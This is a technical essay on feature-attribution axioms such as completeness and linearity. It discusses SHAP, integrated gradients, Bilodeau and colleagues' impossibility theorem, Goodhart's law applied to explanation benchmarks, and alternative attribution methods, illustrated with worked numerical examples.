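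The number of pairs is also a practical problem, since a hundred active units on each side produce 10,000 terms. One response is to train the model to attend to fewer tokens. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this with GPT-2, and its graphs needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the total attribution. Another is to split the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable components and attribute the scores to those instead of to many units, as Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) do in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace why each head attends where it does without training a substitute model.

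Recent graphs don't all rely on the same axioms. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a reasoning model with the model it came from, and computes edges with a gradient method that also satisfies the axioms of layer-wise relevance propagation. Layer-wise relevance propagation methods violate implementation invariance, which is a defect when the aim is to explain a model's output in terms of its inputs. The violation matters less inside a network, because two models that compute the same function by different steps should have different graphs.

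## Do complete and linear methods answer the questions users ask?

Complete and linear methods often can't answer questions about how a model behaves near the input, such as whether a higher income would raise a loan applicant's score or whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that these methods can do no better than random guessing at such questions when the model comes from a moderately rich class. Completeness ties an attribution to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, but these users are asking how the output changes when the input changes slightly.

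### What the theorem requires of a method

The narrower linearity of Bilodeau and colleagues only requires a method to explain an additive model, F = f_1(x_1) + … + f_n(x_n), term by term. Together with completeness, it gives

A_i(F) = f_i(x_i) − the average of f_i over the baselines.

This version of linearity is easier to satisfy than the usual one, so the theorem covers more methods. It even covers guided integrated gradients, which is not linear in the usual sense. On an additive model, every path from x′ to x gives feature i the same attribution, f_i(x_i) − f_i(x_i′), so guided integrated gradients satisfies this easier version.

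Completeness, the usual linearity and the dummy axiom together imply the formula, so SHAP and integrated gradients both satisfy it.

### The user's question as a hypothesis test

For a given feature j and distance δ, the user wants to know how the output changes as x_j moves within δ of its current value while the other features stay fixed. For the watermark, the null hypothesis could be that the output stays constant over this range, and the alternative that it varies significantly.

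A test is any rule that takes the attributions and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its specificity is the probability that it keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when it is false. Each hypothesis covers many models, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them, so both measures use the worst case. A perfect test scores 1 on both. A biased coin that rejects with probability q, regardless of the attributions, has a specificity of 1 − q and a sensitivity of q.

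### Four models of one feature

Suppose a model has a single feature z, the baseline is 0 and the input is 4. A user asks how the model behaves when z is between 3 and 5. Completeness alone determines the attribution to z, which is the model's output at 4 minus its output at 0, so SHAP, integrated gradients and every other complete method agree on it.

| Model | Formula | Between 3 and 5 | Attribution at 4 |
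|---|---|---|---|
| A | z/2 | rises by 0.5 per unit | 2 |
| B | z up to 2, then 2 | flat | 2 |
| C | 2z up to 2, then 6 − z | falls by 1 per unit | 2 |
| D | 4.5 − z up to 3, then z/2 | rises by 0.5 per unit | −2.5 |

Models A, B and C have the same attribution but behave differently near the input. Models A and D behave identically near the input but have attributions of opposite sign. A user who sees an attribution of 2 and concludes that the output is rising is right about A but wrong about C.

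Randomising the answer doesn't help. If the user answers "rising" with probability q whenever the attribution is 2, the answer is right for A with probability q and for C with probability 1 − q. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user guessed by flipping a coin.

Averaging over baselines doesn't help either. If the baseline is 0 or 2 with equal probability, A's attribution is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and C's is 2 − 2 = 0. But we can change C for inputs below 2 so that its output at 0 is −3 instead of 0. Its average baseline output is then 0.5, so its attribution is 1.5, the same as A's, and C still decreases between 3 and 5.

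### The theorem and its proof

For any complete and linear method, and any test that uses only its attributions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A test that detects 90% of the cases where the null hypothesis is false can therefore guarantee a specificity of at most 10%. This result requires the model class to contain enough piecewise-linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent. It also requires the baseline to sometimes fall outside the range the user asks about, because the proof alters the model there.

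The proof extends the comparison of A and C to any number of features:

1. Take two additive models, f and g, where f satisfies the null hypothesis and g the alternative.
2. By completeness and linearity, each feature's attribution is its own term's value at the input minus that term's average over the baselines.
3. Change each term of g far from the input, raising or lowering it where the baselines lie, until its attribution equals the one in f. The behaviour of g near the input stays the same, so g still satisfies the alternative.
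4. The two models now have identical attributions for all features, so any test rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability q for both. Its specificity is at most 1 − q and its sensitivity at most q.

SHAP and integrated gradients are also linear in the usual sense, so for them the model need not be additive. We can take any network and add a term that is zero near the input and nonzero at the baseline. In the running example, f = x1 + 2·x2 + 6·x1·x2 with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), both methods give (4, 5). Now add ReLU(4 − 8·x1), which falls from 4 at x1 = 0 to 0 at x1 = 0.5 and stays there. The attributions become (0, 5), even though the function is unchanged near the input, where the output still rises by 7 per unit of x1.

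The theorem assumes that a method is both complete and linear. Caraker and colleagues report that it proves "completeness and linearity cannot coexist", but if it did, no method would satisfy its conditions and it would not apply to SHAP or integrated gradients, its main examples.

### Recourse and spurious features

In the recourse task, the user wants to know whether to increase or decrease a feature. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) restates the test as comparing the model's average output over the range just above the current value with its average over the range just below. For model A these averages are 2.25 and 1.75, so the user should increase the feature. For model C they are 1.5 and 2.5, so the same user should decrease it, even though the attribution is the same.

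The attribution can mislead even if nobody alters the model. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) considers the model x1 − x2² for a person with x2 = 4, where raising x2 lowers the output at a rate of 8 per unit. If x2 is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, the Shapley value of x2 is 13 − 16 = −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the Shapley value is 28 − 16 = 12. The sign of the attribution changes with the population, although the right advice for this person stays the same.

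A score near zero does not show that a model ignores a spurious feature. The model |z − 2| outputs 2 at both the baseline z = 0 and the input z = 4, so a complete method gives z a score of zero, even though the output rises by 1 per unit of z at the input. Two ReLU units can compute this function, since |z − 2| = ReLU(z − 2) + ReLU(2 − z). An engineer who relies on this score to check a watermark could wrongly conclude that a classifier doesn't depend on it.

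Checking more inputs can show that a feature matters somewhere. At inputs of 1, 4 and 5, the attributions for |z − 2| are −1, 0 and 1, so their average absolute value is 2/3. Practitioners often discard features whose average is small, and *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) examines this practice formally. But even with a large average, the engineer would not know whether the watermark affected this particular image.

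The gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. In one of Bilodeau and colleagues' tests, the user has to tell whether moving a feature by up to δ can change the output by more than a given amount or by at most half that amount. The gradient can pass this test, as Enouen and Liu report. But δ must be small enough for the slope to stay nearly constant, because a model can be flat at the input and steep a short distance away.

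### Simple models

This problem does not arise if the model is linear, because the attribution is the slope times the change from the baseline, so dividing by that change gives the slope everywhere. But the guarantee does not extend far beyond linear models. With baseline 0 and input 4, the quadratic 1.5·z − 0.25·z² and the linear function z/2 have the same attribution of 2, but at the input the quadratic falls by 0.5 per unit while z/2 rises by 0.5.

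The attribution is still useful if we know how strongly the model can curve. If the second derivative of a one-feature model is at most M in absolute value, then by Taylor's theorem the attribution divided by x − x′ differs from the slope at x by at most M·|x − x′|/2. With an attribution of 2, a distance of 4 and M = 0.1, the slope at the input lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The slope can change by at most another 0.1 between the input and 3 or 5, so the output must rise all the way from 3 to 5. With M = 0.25 or more, this calculation no longer guarantees a positive slope at the input.

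Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a version for many features. If a method satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity, its attributions for a smooth model equal the slopes times the changes from the baseline, plus a remainder. For methods that respond smoothly to changes in the model, this remainder has a bound proportional to the model's largest curvature. The bound is not directly useful for a ReLU network, because the network's slope jumps at every kink.

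### Experiments with trained networks

A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether the same problem arises in trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy on real data, computed SHAP and integrated gradients for various features, and compared the results with the networks' actual behaviour near the input. They checked whether the output was increasing or decreasing for recourse, and whether it was flat or varying for spurious features.

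Their examples include recourse on the Wine Quality data and spurious features on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In both, sensitivity and specificity summed to about 1. The tests were sometimes more than 50% accurate, but so was guessing, because the two answers were not equally common. If the output rises in 80% of cases, always answering "rising" is right 80% of the time without using any explanation.

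These results matter because nobody designed the networks to produce misleading attributions. They do not show that attributions fail equally on every dataset, since the outcome depends on how nonlinear the network is between the baselines and the input.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model on inputs that resolve it. Evaluating the output at 3 and 5 gives 1.5 and 2.5 for model A, 2 and 2 for model B, and 3 and 1 for model C. These two runs distinguish the three models, which no complete attribution can do. An applicant who wants to know whether a salary of 50,000 would be enough, with everything else unchanged, needs only one run.

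A guarantee about a whole range takes more model runs and requires a limit L on how fast the output can change per unit of the feature. Suppose L is 10 and the user wants to detect any change of at least ε = 0.5 within a distance of δ = 1 from the input. The output needs a distance of at least 0.05 to change that much and the same distance to change back. Twenty well-spaced runs, plus the one at the input, leave no gap wide enough to hide such a change.

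Runs at random points are less efficient. In the worst case, the change appears only at the edge of the range, where it affects a fraction ε/(2Lδ) of the points. The sensitivity of n random runs is therefore at least

1 − (1 − ε/(2Lδ))^n,

and the specificity is 1, because a constant model never shows a change. With the numbers above, a sensitivity of 95% takes 119 runs. (The formula on Bilodeau and colleagues' poster has 2ε/(Lδ) as the fraction. If ε is three quarters of Lδ, that gives a sensitivity of 1.5 for a single run, which is impossible.)

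Checking ten features one at a time at this precision takes 200 runs, about as many as integrated gradients can need for one explanation. Checking all combinations of the ten features takes 20^10 runs, or about 10 trillion. A precise question can be answered with far fewer. If the engineer treats the whole watermark as one feature that is either present or absent, two runs are enough.

Direct queries have other limits. Users rarely know L for a neural network, and without it they can't rule out a sharp change between two tested points. Applicants usually can't run the bank's model themselves. A query's answer also describes only the model, so it doesn't tell an applicant whether income can rise while everything else stays the same.

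### How free are real models?

The proof compares models that agree near the input and differ elsewhere. Training limits these differences when the baselines come from the data, because all accurate models then have roughly the same average output over the baselines. But in that case, the attribution for a one-feature model is only the difference between the prediction and the average, which doesn't reveal the slope. When the baseline is a black image or an applicant with no income, there may be no training data nearby to constrain the model's output, which can then vary almost as freely as in the theorem.

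*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies how much a user has to know about a model before an explanation adds anything. It starts with the class of models the user considers possible and removes those that disagree with the observed prediction. An explanation is "informative" if it rules out further patterns of outputs on a random sample of inputs. This is a much weaker requirement than answering a particular question.

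By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth when the features are continuous. When SHAP averages over missing features, its values at an input depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. Randomly sampled points almost never share a value exactly, so a deep enough tree can put each point in its own tiny region and give that region any output without changing the SHAP values. The argument doesn't directly apply to features such as the number of children, where many people share the same value.

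If the tree's depth is at most K, SHAP becomes informative. Such a tree has at most 2^K regions, and if a sample uses all of them, the tree can't also match arbitrary SHAP values. This answers the objection only in principle, because a model that sums 500 trees of depth 6 may need a depth of up to 3,000 when written as a single tree, and a limit that high excludes very little.

The gradient has a similar weakness. Günther and colleagues prove that it is uninformative for differentiable functions, even if their slope is bounded, and becomes informative only if the slope cannot change too fast. For example, adding 0.001·sin(1000·z) to z/2 changes the output by at most 0.001 but makes the slope vary between −0.5 and 1.5. The attribution at 4 stays close to 2, so here the complete method reflects the overall trend better than the gradient does.

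These negative results still hold if a user sees explanations for any finite number of inputs. However, they concern what the user can rule out with certainty. Most people would use explanations to draw probable conclusions, and Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could support those.

### Is linearity to blame?

*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the theorem and similar failures to the usual linearity axiom. A linear method gives the same attributions after any change to the value function whose own attributions are all zero. With ten features, the Shapley value reduces 1,023 Möbius coefficients to ten numbers, so the function can change in 1,013 independent directions without affecting the attributions.

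They show that such changes can alter which order of adding features keeps the output highest along the way. They also give two four-player games in which ranking players by Shapley value gives the best order for each game but the worst order for their sum. Their alternative methods drop linearity and completeness, and fit the value function as closely as possible with a sum of single-feature terms.

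These methods may produce better rankings, but Bilodeau and colleagues' result still applies to them. Models A, B and C have the same value function, v(∅) = 0 and v({1}) = 2, so any method that uses only the value function, linear or not, must give them the same attribution. The value function keeps only each model's outputs at the baseline and the input, so the information about the slope is lost before the method is applied.

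### Height and slope

Enouen and Liu reply that SHAP should not be judged by tests like these. In an additive model, a feature's SHAP value is the height of its own curve relative to the curve's average, so a single value should not be expected to reveal the slope. They recommend computing SHAP values at several inputs that differ in one feature, and they call the result the SHAP trace. For model C, the SHAP values at 3, 4 and 5 are 3, 2 and 1, so the trace shows that the output is falling.

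This fairly describes what SHAP measures, and the trace answers both the recourse and the spurious-feature questions. But the trace requires running the model at the neighbouring inputs, as direct queries do, and each SHAP value usually takes many runs, whereas a query takes one.

The trace is also easy to misread when features interact. For the model 2·x1 − 3·x1·x2 with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), raising x1 lowers the output by 1 per unit. But the Shapley value of feature 1 is 2·x1 − 1.5·x1·x2, which rises by 0.5 per unit, because half of the interaction term goes to feature 2. An applicant who follows feature 1's trace would change x1 in the wrong direction. Adding up both features' scores at each input gives the right answer, but by completeness that sum is just the model's output minus a constant.

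Such interactions are common in practice. On bicycle rental data, Enouen and Liu's additive model had an error of 17.4%, compared with 6.59% for a neural network. Allowing interactions among up to three features reduced the error to 6.23%. The time of day matters differently on working days and weekends, and a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, can't represent this.

A more recent proposal keeps the explanation and adds the missing information about nearby inputs. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose that providers state where an explanation stays valid. In their loan example, which uses a decision tree trained on German credit data, the advice to the applicant is to open a savings account and deposit at least 100 marks. According to the card, this advice holds for any larger amount as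 long as the applicant does not open a checking account, but a change of job could invalidate it. Their card for SHAP in medical diagnosis reports how stable the values are and whether they track the prediction, which they do only if interactions are weak. In both cases, the provider has to examine the model around the input before issuing the card.

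## Does satisfying the axioms make an explanation good?

Satisfying the axioms doesn't make an explanation good, although the axioms do rule out some bad ones. For example, a method that always gives feature 1 the whole change in output is complete and linear, but the dummy axiom excludes it. Methods that the axioms allow can still contradict each other. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, compare explanations of a neural network's prediction that a patient has diabetes. SHAP gives the patient's body mass index a negative score, as evidence against diabetes, while integrated gradients gives it a positive one. Both methods are complete and linear, so a doctor can't use these two axioms to decide which sign to believe.

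### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The usual wording today is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a proxy can come apart from the goal it stands for:

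- In the regressional variant, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky noise. If goal and noise are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same spread, a candidate that scores 2 has an expected true quality of 1.
- In the extremal variant, the proxy tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than its design allows.
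- In the causal variant, someone acts on the proxy in a way that breaks its link to the goal. A teacher who alters grades raises the grades, but the pupils learn nothing more.
- In the adversarial variant, other people exploit the proxy for their own ends. In a story from colonial India, people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

The damage depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, a higher score goes with a worse result among the top scores.

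Applying this to axioms is an argument by analogy. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss metrics that people measure, whereas a method satisfies completeness or it doesn't, and a proof settles the matter. Nobody can fake a valid proof, and a proof contains no noise, so the regressional variant has no clear counterpart. The other three do:

- Completeness and linearity look right on linear models, where each attribution is the slope times the change in the feature. Deep networks are a different regime, in which Bilodeau and colleagues showed that the same axioms guarantee nothing about the slope.
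- A designer can make attributions complete by rescaling them or adding a remainder term, without learning anything more about the model.
- Someone who wants to hide what a model does can choose a method that satisfies every axiom and still gives a misleading answer.

The analogy with Goodhart's law is weakest at its starting point, because the law describes a correlation that held before people relied on it. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they couldn't think of a suitable empirical test, so they had no such correlation.

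### A misleading explanation that satisfies every axiom

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack by Slack and colleagues on KernelSHAP. The attacker builds a model that discriminates against real applicants but behaves differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP creates when it removes features.

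A model with three features shows how this works. Let x1 be the applicant's group and x2 a harmless feature unrelated to it. For every real applicant, the third feature, x3, is 1 if x1 and x2 are equal and 0 otherwise. The model outputs x1 if x3 follows this rule and x2 if it does not.

With the baseline (0, 0, 1) and the input (1, 1, 1), switching on the group alone gives (1, 0, 1), which no real applicant can have, so the model outputs x2, which is 0. Switching on the harmless feature alone gives (0, 1, 1), and the output is 1. With both on, the output is also 1. The Shapley value is therefore 0 for the group and 1 for the harmless feature, although the model decides every real application by group alone.

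Completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry all hold. The trick is visible with the conditional value function, which averages only over real applicants. If the four possible kinds of applicant are equally common, it gives 1/3 to the group and 1/12 to each of the other features. But the conditional value function can credit features that a model doesn't use, and Shapley's axioms don't determine which value function to choose.

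### Inflated benchmark scores

Researchers have tested Goodhart's law on scores for explanation quality, which are the measures most similar to axioms. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) warns that the validity of such a score can "wear off". A score may work well for the systems on which researchers first checked it, but once developers build new systems to raise the score, nobody knows whether it still works for those.

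Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show how far such scores can rise without any improvement in the explanations. Their first target is ERASER, a benchmark for explanations that highlight the important words in a text. It uses two scores:

- Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when one deletes the highlighted words.
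- Sufficiency, as Hsia and colleagues define it, is the model's confidence on the highlighted words alone minus its confidence on the full text.

Suppose a model is 70% confident that a film review is positive. Its confidence is 40% without the highlighted words and 80% on those words alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.3 and sufficiency 0.1. Their sum is the confidence on the highlighted words alone minus the confidence without them, so it can't exceed 1.

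Texts with missing words look different from normal ones. Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to recognise whether a text was an original, only the highlighted words or only the remaining words. They then added a wrapper that passes original texts to the model as usual, but sets the confidence in the predicted label to 1 for texts with only the highlighted words and to 0 for texts with only the remaining words.

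The table shows the results for film reviews, with the top 10% of words highlighted. LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for altered versions of the text.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | With the wrapper | Sum of both scores | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
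| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

Random highlighting with the wrapper scored twice as high as the best method without the wrapper, and the model's accuracy on the reviews did not change. Across all datasets and methods, the detector recognised 99% of original texts, so predictions and explanations stayed almost the same. On two of the five datasets, the wrapper lowered the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by up to 1.5 points.

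The second target, EVAL-X, is meant to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, for example by highlighting a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". A separate evaluator, trained on texts with random words hidden, predicts the label from the highlighted words. Hsia and colleagues took the model's prediction and highlighted the words in the text most typical of that label in the training data. With ten words, the evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for the model. This was just within the 10% drop they allowed before counting an explanation as a code.

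These are deliberate attacks, and the first works only if the attacker controls the model and a detector can recognise the altered texts. They don't show that ordinary competition would ruin the scores. Hsia and colleagues point out that researchers had to make real advances in computer vision to lower the error rate on ImageNet, so a target can remain a good measure.

Shapley values computed for the wrapped model still sum exactly to its change in output, as they would for any model, so checking completeness can't reveal that someone has tampered with it.

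### Scoring explanations without an answer key

Better tests would help, because many papers that propose explanation methods run none. Rawal and colleagues cite a survey of about 300 such papers. A third evaluated their methods only with anecdotes, and one in seven ran a user study.

Rawal and colleagues object to two common kinds of score. One compares an explanation with a supposedly correct answer, such as the coefficients of a linear model. Many of these scores depend only on the order and signs of the features, so an explanation gets the same score whether the coefficients are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98. The other kind changes the important features and measures how much the output moves. Many explanation methods work the same way, so such a score can favour the methods that share its assumptions.

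They propose three principles. The quality of an explanation should depend on the case and on the model, but not on how the model behaves for unrealistic inputs. Their own score, AXE, works as follows:

1. For each case, take the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring sign.
2. Find the k cases in the data that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the case from its outputs for those k cases.
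4. Report how often the prediction is right.

In the example with the disguised model, the group predicts the output for every real applicant, while the harmless feature predicts it no better than chance. AXE therefore favours the explanation that names the group. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that AXE detected such disguises 100% of the time. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions but may reach them in different ways.

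AXE also has limits, because it uses only the models' outputs on the data. Suppose F = x1, G = x2, and the two features are always equal in the data. Any explanation then gets the same AXE score for F as for G. An explanation of F that names only x2 gets a perfect score, even though with a fixed baseline the dummy axiom requires x2 to get zero attribution. According to the 2026 paper, explanations should reveal differences in how models work internally, but AXE can help with this only if those differences change the predictions on the data.

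A method designed to deceive could also game AXE by running the same nearest-neighbour check and reporting any features that pass it. This would resemble the attack on EVAL-X.

AXE assumes that a good explanation helps people predict what a model will do, and studies of users give little evidence that satisfying the axioms is enough for this. Kumar and colleagues describe a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP shows but still used it to decide whether a model was ready. Another study found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. Both studies date from 2019–2020 and examined how people use explanation tools, not the axioms themselves.

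### Do the numbers have to add up?

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a blog post that defends using integrated gradients inside networks, lists completeness among its requirements. One commenter saw no need for completeness and thought no sensible method could achieve it, either for networks or for other kinds of attribution, such as in decision-making. Another commenter, apparently one of the post's authors, replied that completeness normalises attributions and that unbounded numbers hardly count as attributions. Both said they were not very confident.

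The three-person majority vote from the earlier sections illustrates the commenter's point. If all three members vote yes, removing any one vote doesn't change the outcome, but completeness and symmetry give each member an attribution of 1/3. If someone wants to know whether the decision would have been different without a particular member, the right attribution is 0.

Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, so the argument about normalisation is weaker than it looks. Path methods whose paths double back can satisfy completeness with individual attributions of any size, unless another axiom, such as non-decreasing positivity, limits them.

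Even a bounded share may not match any change in the output. In the running example, f = x1 + 2·x2 + 6·x1·x2, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 4, but switching it on adds either 1 or 7. *Feature Importance* (2023) makes a similar objection by asking what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) repeats this criticism, crediting Verdinelli and Wasserman, and adds that the size of a Shapley value doesn't correspond to any tangible property, such as a percentage of explained variance. Both papers discuss feature importance across a whole dataset, but the running example shows the same problem for a single prediction.

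Some reasons for choosing integrated gradients have nothing to do with axioms. The discussion under the post compares how much computation it needs with how much ablation needs, where ablation replaces one activation at a time with its baseline. To measure every connection between two layers of 1,000 units each, ablation takes about a million passes through the network. Integrated gradients with 50 steps takes about 50,000 forward and backward passes, though ablation needs less computation for a single connection.

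### Do explanations have to add across models?

Kumar and colleagues argue that the sum of two games has little meaning. They quote Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook, which calls additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms, symmetry and dummy. *Feature Importance* asks why importance should be additive when features interact.

Sums are less artificial in machine learning than in game theory. A random forest averages many decision trees, and a boosted model adds them up, so linearity lets one explain each tree separately. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) also interprets a feature's value as a measure of how much the feature improves a classifier's fit to the data. Linearity then means that a feature's value on two pooled datasets is the sum of its values on each. This holds if the same classifiers are scored by their total error,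 but it can fail if they are retrained on the pooled data.

Kumar and colleagues' main example is a product of independent features that each average zero. If any feature is missing, the average output is zero, so each feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. If two features have values 10 and 0.1, for example, the output is 1 and each gets 1/2. Kumar and colleagues consider this uninformative because it ignores the difference in size.

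Completeness and symmetry alone require equal shares here, because all the features play the same role in the value function, so linearity is not responsible for this result. Kumar and colleagues also describe a non-linear rule that gives unused features nothing and divides the output equally among the rest. (Their formula mistakenly divides by the number of unused features.) This rule gives the same halves for the product, and it does worse than the Shapley value on simple sums. For 10·x1 + 0.1·x2 at (1, 1), it gives each feature 5.05. Kumar and colleagues concede that additivity seems necessary for meaningful numbers in additive models.

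Their example with a duplicate feature is harder to answer. Suppose the model is the product A·B, evaluated at (1, 1), where A and B are independent and have mean zero, so each gets 1/2. If we add a feature C that always equals B and use the conditional value function, A's share rises to 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each. All four axioms hold in both cases, but none determines whether C should count as a separate feature. If B is a protected characteristic and C is a perfect stand-in for it, audits with and without C would report different numbers for effectively the same model.

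By Young's theorem, critics who reject additivity must also give up the marginality axiom if they want a complete and symmetric method other than Shapley values. *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) uses the theorem to justify Shapley values for classifiers. In that paper, marginality means that a feature gets the same value in two datasets if it adds the same amount to every group of features in both.

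### The nucleolus

One such method is the nucleolus, another rule from game theory. For any complete attribution, define a group's complaint as

v(S) − the sum of the attributions to the features in S.

A group's complaint is positive if the group produces more on its own than its members receive. The nucleolus is the complete attribution that makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. (Game theorists call this version the prenucleolus, because it does not guarantee each player at least what that player produces alone.) The nucleolus satisfies completeness, symmetry and dummy but not linearity.

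In the example with the duplicate, A produces 1 with either B or C. The nucleolus gives 1 to A and 0 to both B and C. If B received any credit, A and C would together get less than the 1 they can produce without B. The same argument applies to C.

The nucleolus is not linear. It gives (1, 0, 0) in the previous game and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in the three-feature product game, so linearity would require (4/3, 1/3, 1/3) for their sum. In the summed game, A produces 1 with either of the other features and 2 with both, and the nucleolus gives (1, 1/2, 1/2).

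One can therefore give up linearity and keep the other three axioms, but the result is not a better explanation. An auditor who saw zeros for B and C might conclude that neither mattered, although the original prediction, A·B, depends on B as much as on A. Complaints make sense for business partners, who can leave and work on their own, but features can't leave a model. Because the nucleolus isn't linear, it also loses the practical advantage of explaining a forest tree by tree.

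### Building up from simple models

Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity but do not require completeness or dummy. They start with models simple enough to explain with confidence, then add up those explanations to explain more complex models. For two features between 0 and 1, the simple models are rectangles, which output 1 if x1 lies in one interval and x2 in another, and 0 otherwise. If x1 is in its interval, feature 1's score is the width of x2's interval. Feature 2's score follows the same rule with the roles exchanged. For example, if the rectangle requires x1 to be at most 0.1 and allows any x2, then at a point inside it feature 1 gets a score of 1 and feature 2 gets 0.1. The lower score for feature 2 seems sensible, because x2 always meets its condition.

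A fine enough grid of rectangles can approximate any continuous model. Adding up their scores gives feature 1 the average output with x1 fixed and x2 spread evenly over its range, which is the value shown on a standard chart called a partial dependence plot. In the running example, the scores are 5 and 5.5, the same as under the incomplete averaging rule in the first section. For the model F = x1 at (1, 1), the unused feature 2 gets 1/2. Subtracting the model's average output from each score would correct this to 0, so the result depends on the choice of building block, just as it otherwise depends on the choice of axioms.

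Their case against the standard axioms rests on the theorem from the previous section, which limits how far any method that satisfies the axioms can be from the slope times the change in the feature. Known flaws of that rule, such as its tendency to highlight edges in images, might then carry over to all these methods. But the bound is small only for nearly linear models. In the running example, the slope rule gives (7, 8) and the Shapley value gives (4, 5), a distance of about 4.2. The bound allows a distance of 12, which is more than the total of 9 to be explained.

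The bound also assumes that a tiny change in the model's output can't change the attributions much, and integrated gradients doesn't meet this condition. Adding 0.001·sin(1000·(x1 − x2)) to a model changes its output by at most 0.001, but between (0, 0) and (1, 1) it raises feature 1's attribution by 1 and lowers feature 2's by 1. (For smooth models with little curvature, Taylor's theorem still keeps integrated gradients close to the slope rule.)

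Taimeskhanov and Garreau use a classical theorem to show that if a linear method changes continuously with the model, each attribution is a weighted total of the model's outputs at different inputs, with possibly negative weights. In the running example, the Shapley value of feature 1 is half the sum of the outputs at (1, 1) and (1, 0), minus half the sum of the outputs at (0, 1) and (0, 0). The partial dependence score uses the outputs at all points where x1 = 1. Choosing between such methods therefore means deciding which inputs matter, and this depends on what the user wants to know.

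They also take a step towards finding the attributions that do best on a particular evaluation metric. Given Hsia and colleagues' results, a method designed this way would need testing on something other than that metric.

### No approximation is best everywhere

Taimeskhanov and Garreau cite work that treats many existing methods as approximations of the model near an input. On this view, attribution has a "no free lunch" problem, because the best approximation for one set of inputs is generally not the best for another.

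Model C from the previous section rises by 2 per unit up to z = 2 and then falls by 1 per unit, so its output at z = 4 is 2. A straight line through this point with a slope of −1 is exact between z = 3 and z = 5, but it predicts 6 instead of 0 at the baseline. A complete attribution corresponds to a slope of 0.5, which is exact at the baseline but predicts 2.5 instead of 1 at z = 5. No single slope is exact both at the baseline and around z = 4, a conflict that would not arise if the model were linear.

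The same trade-off arises when features are either present or absent. For x1·x2·x3, the Shapley values of 1/3 predict outputs of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 as the number of features present rises from zero to three. These predictions are exact when none or all of the features are present, but the squared errors over all eight sets of features sum to 5/3. Banzhaf values of 1/4, with a constant of −1/4, reduce this sum to 1/2, the lowest possible for a sum of single-feature terms, but they predict 1/2 when all three features are present and the output is 1. The choice depends on whether someone needs to account for the whole prediction, as the Shapley values do, or to predict what happens when features are removed at random, which the Banzhaf values do better.

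This argument supports choosing a method by task, but only if the task specifies which inputs matter. Kumar and colleagues call for methods designed around specific uses and list questions data scientists might want to answer. One is whether the model relies on a spurious correlation. An engineer can restate this as a comparison of particular inputs. Another is whether accuracy would improve without a certain feature. Answering that requires training a new model, so no approximation of the existing one can do it.
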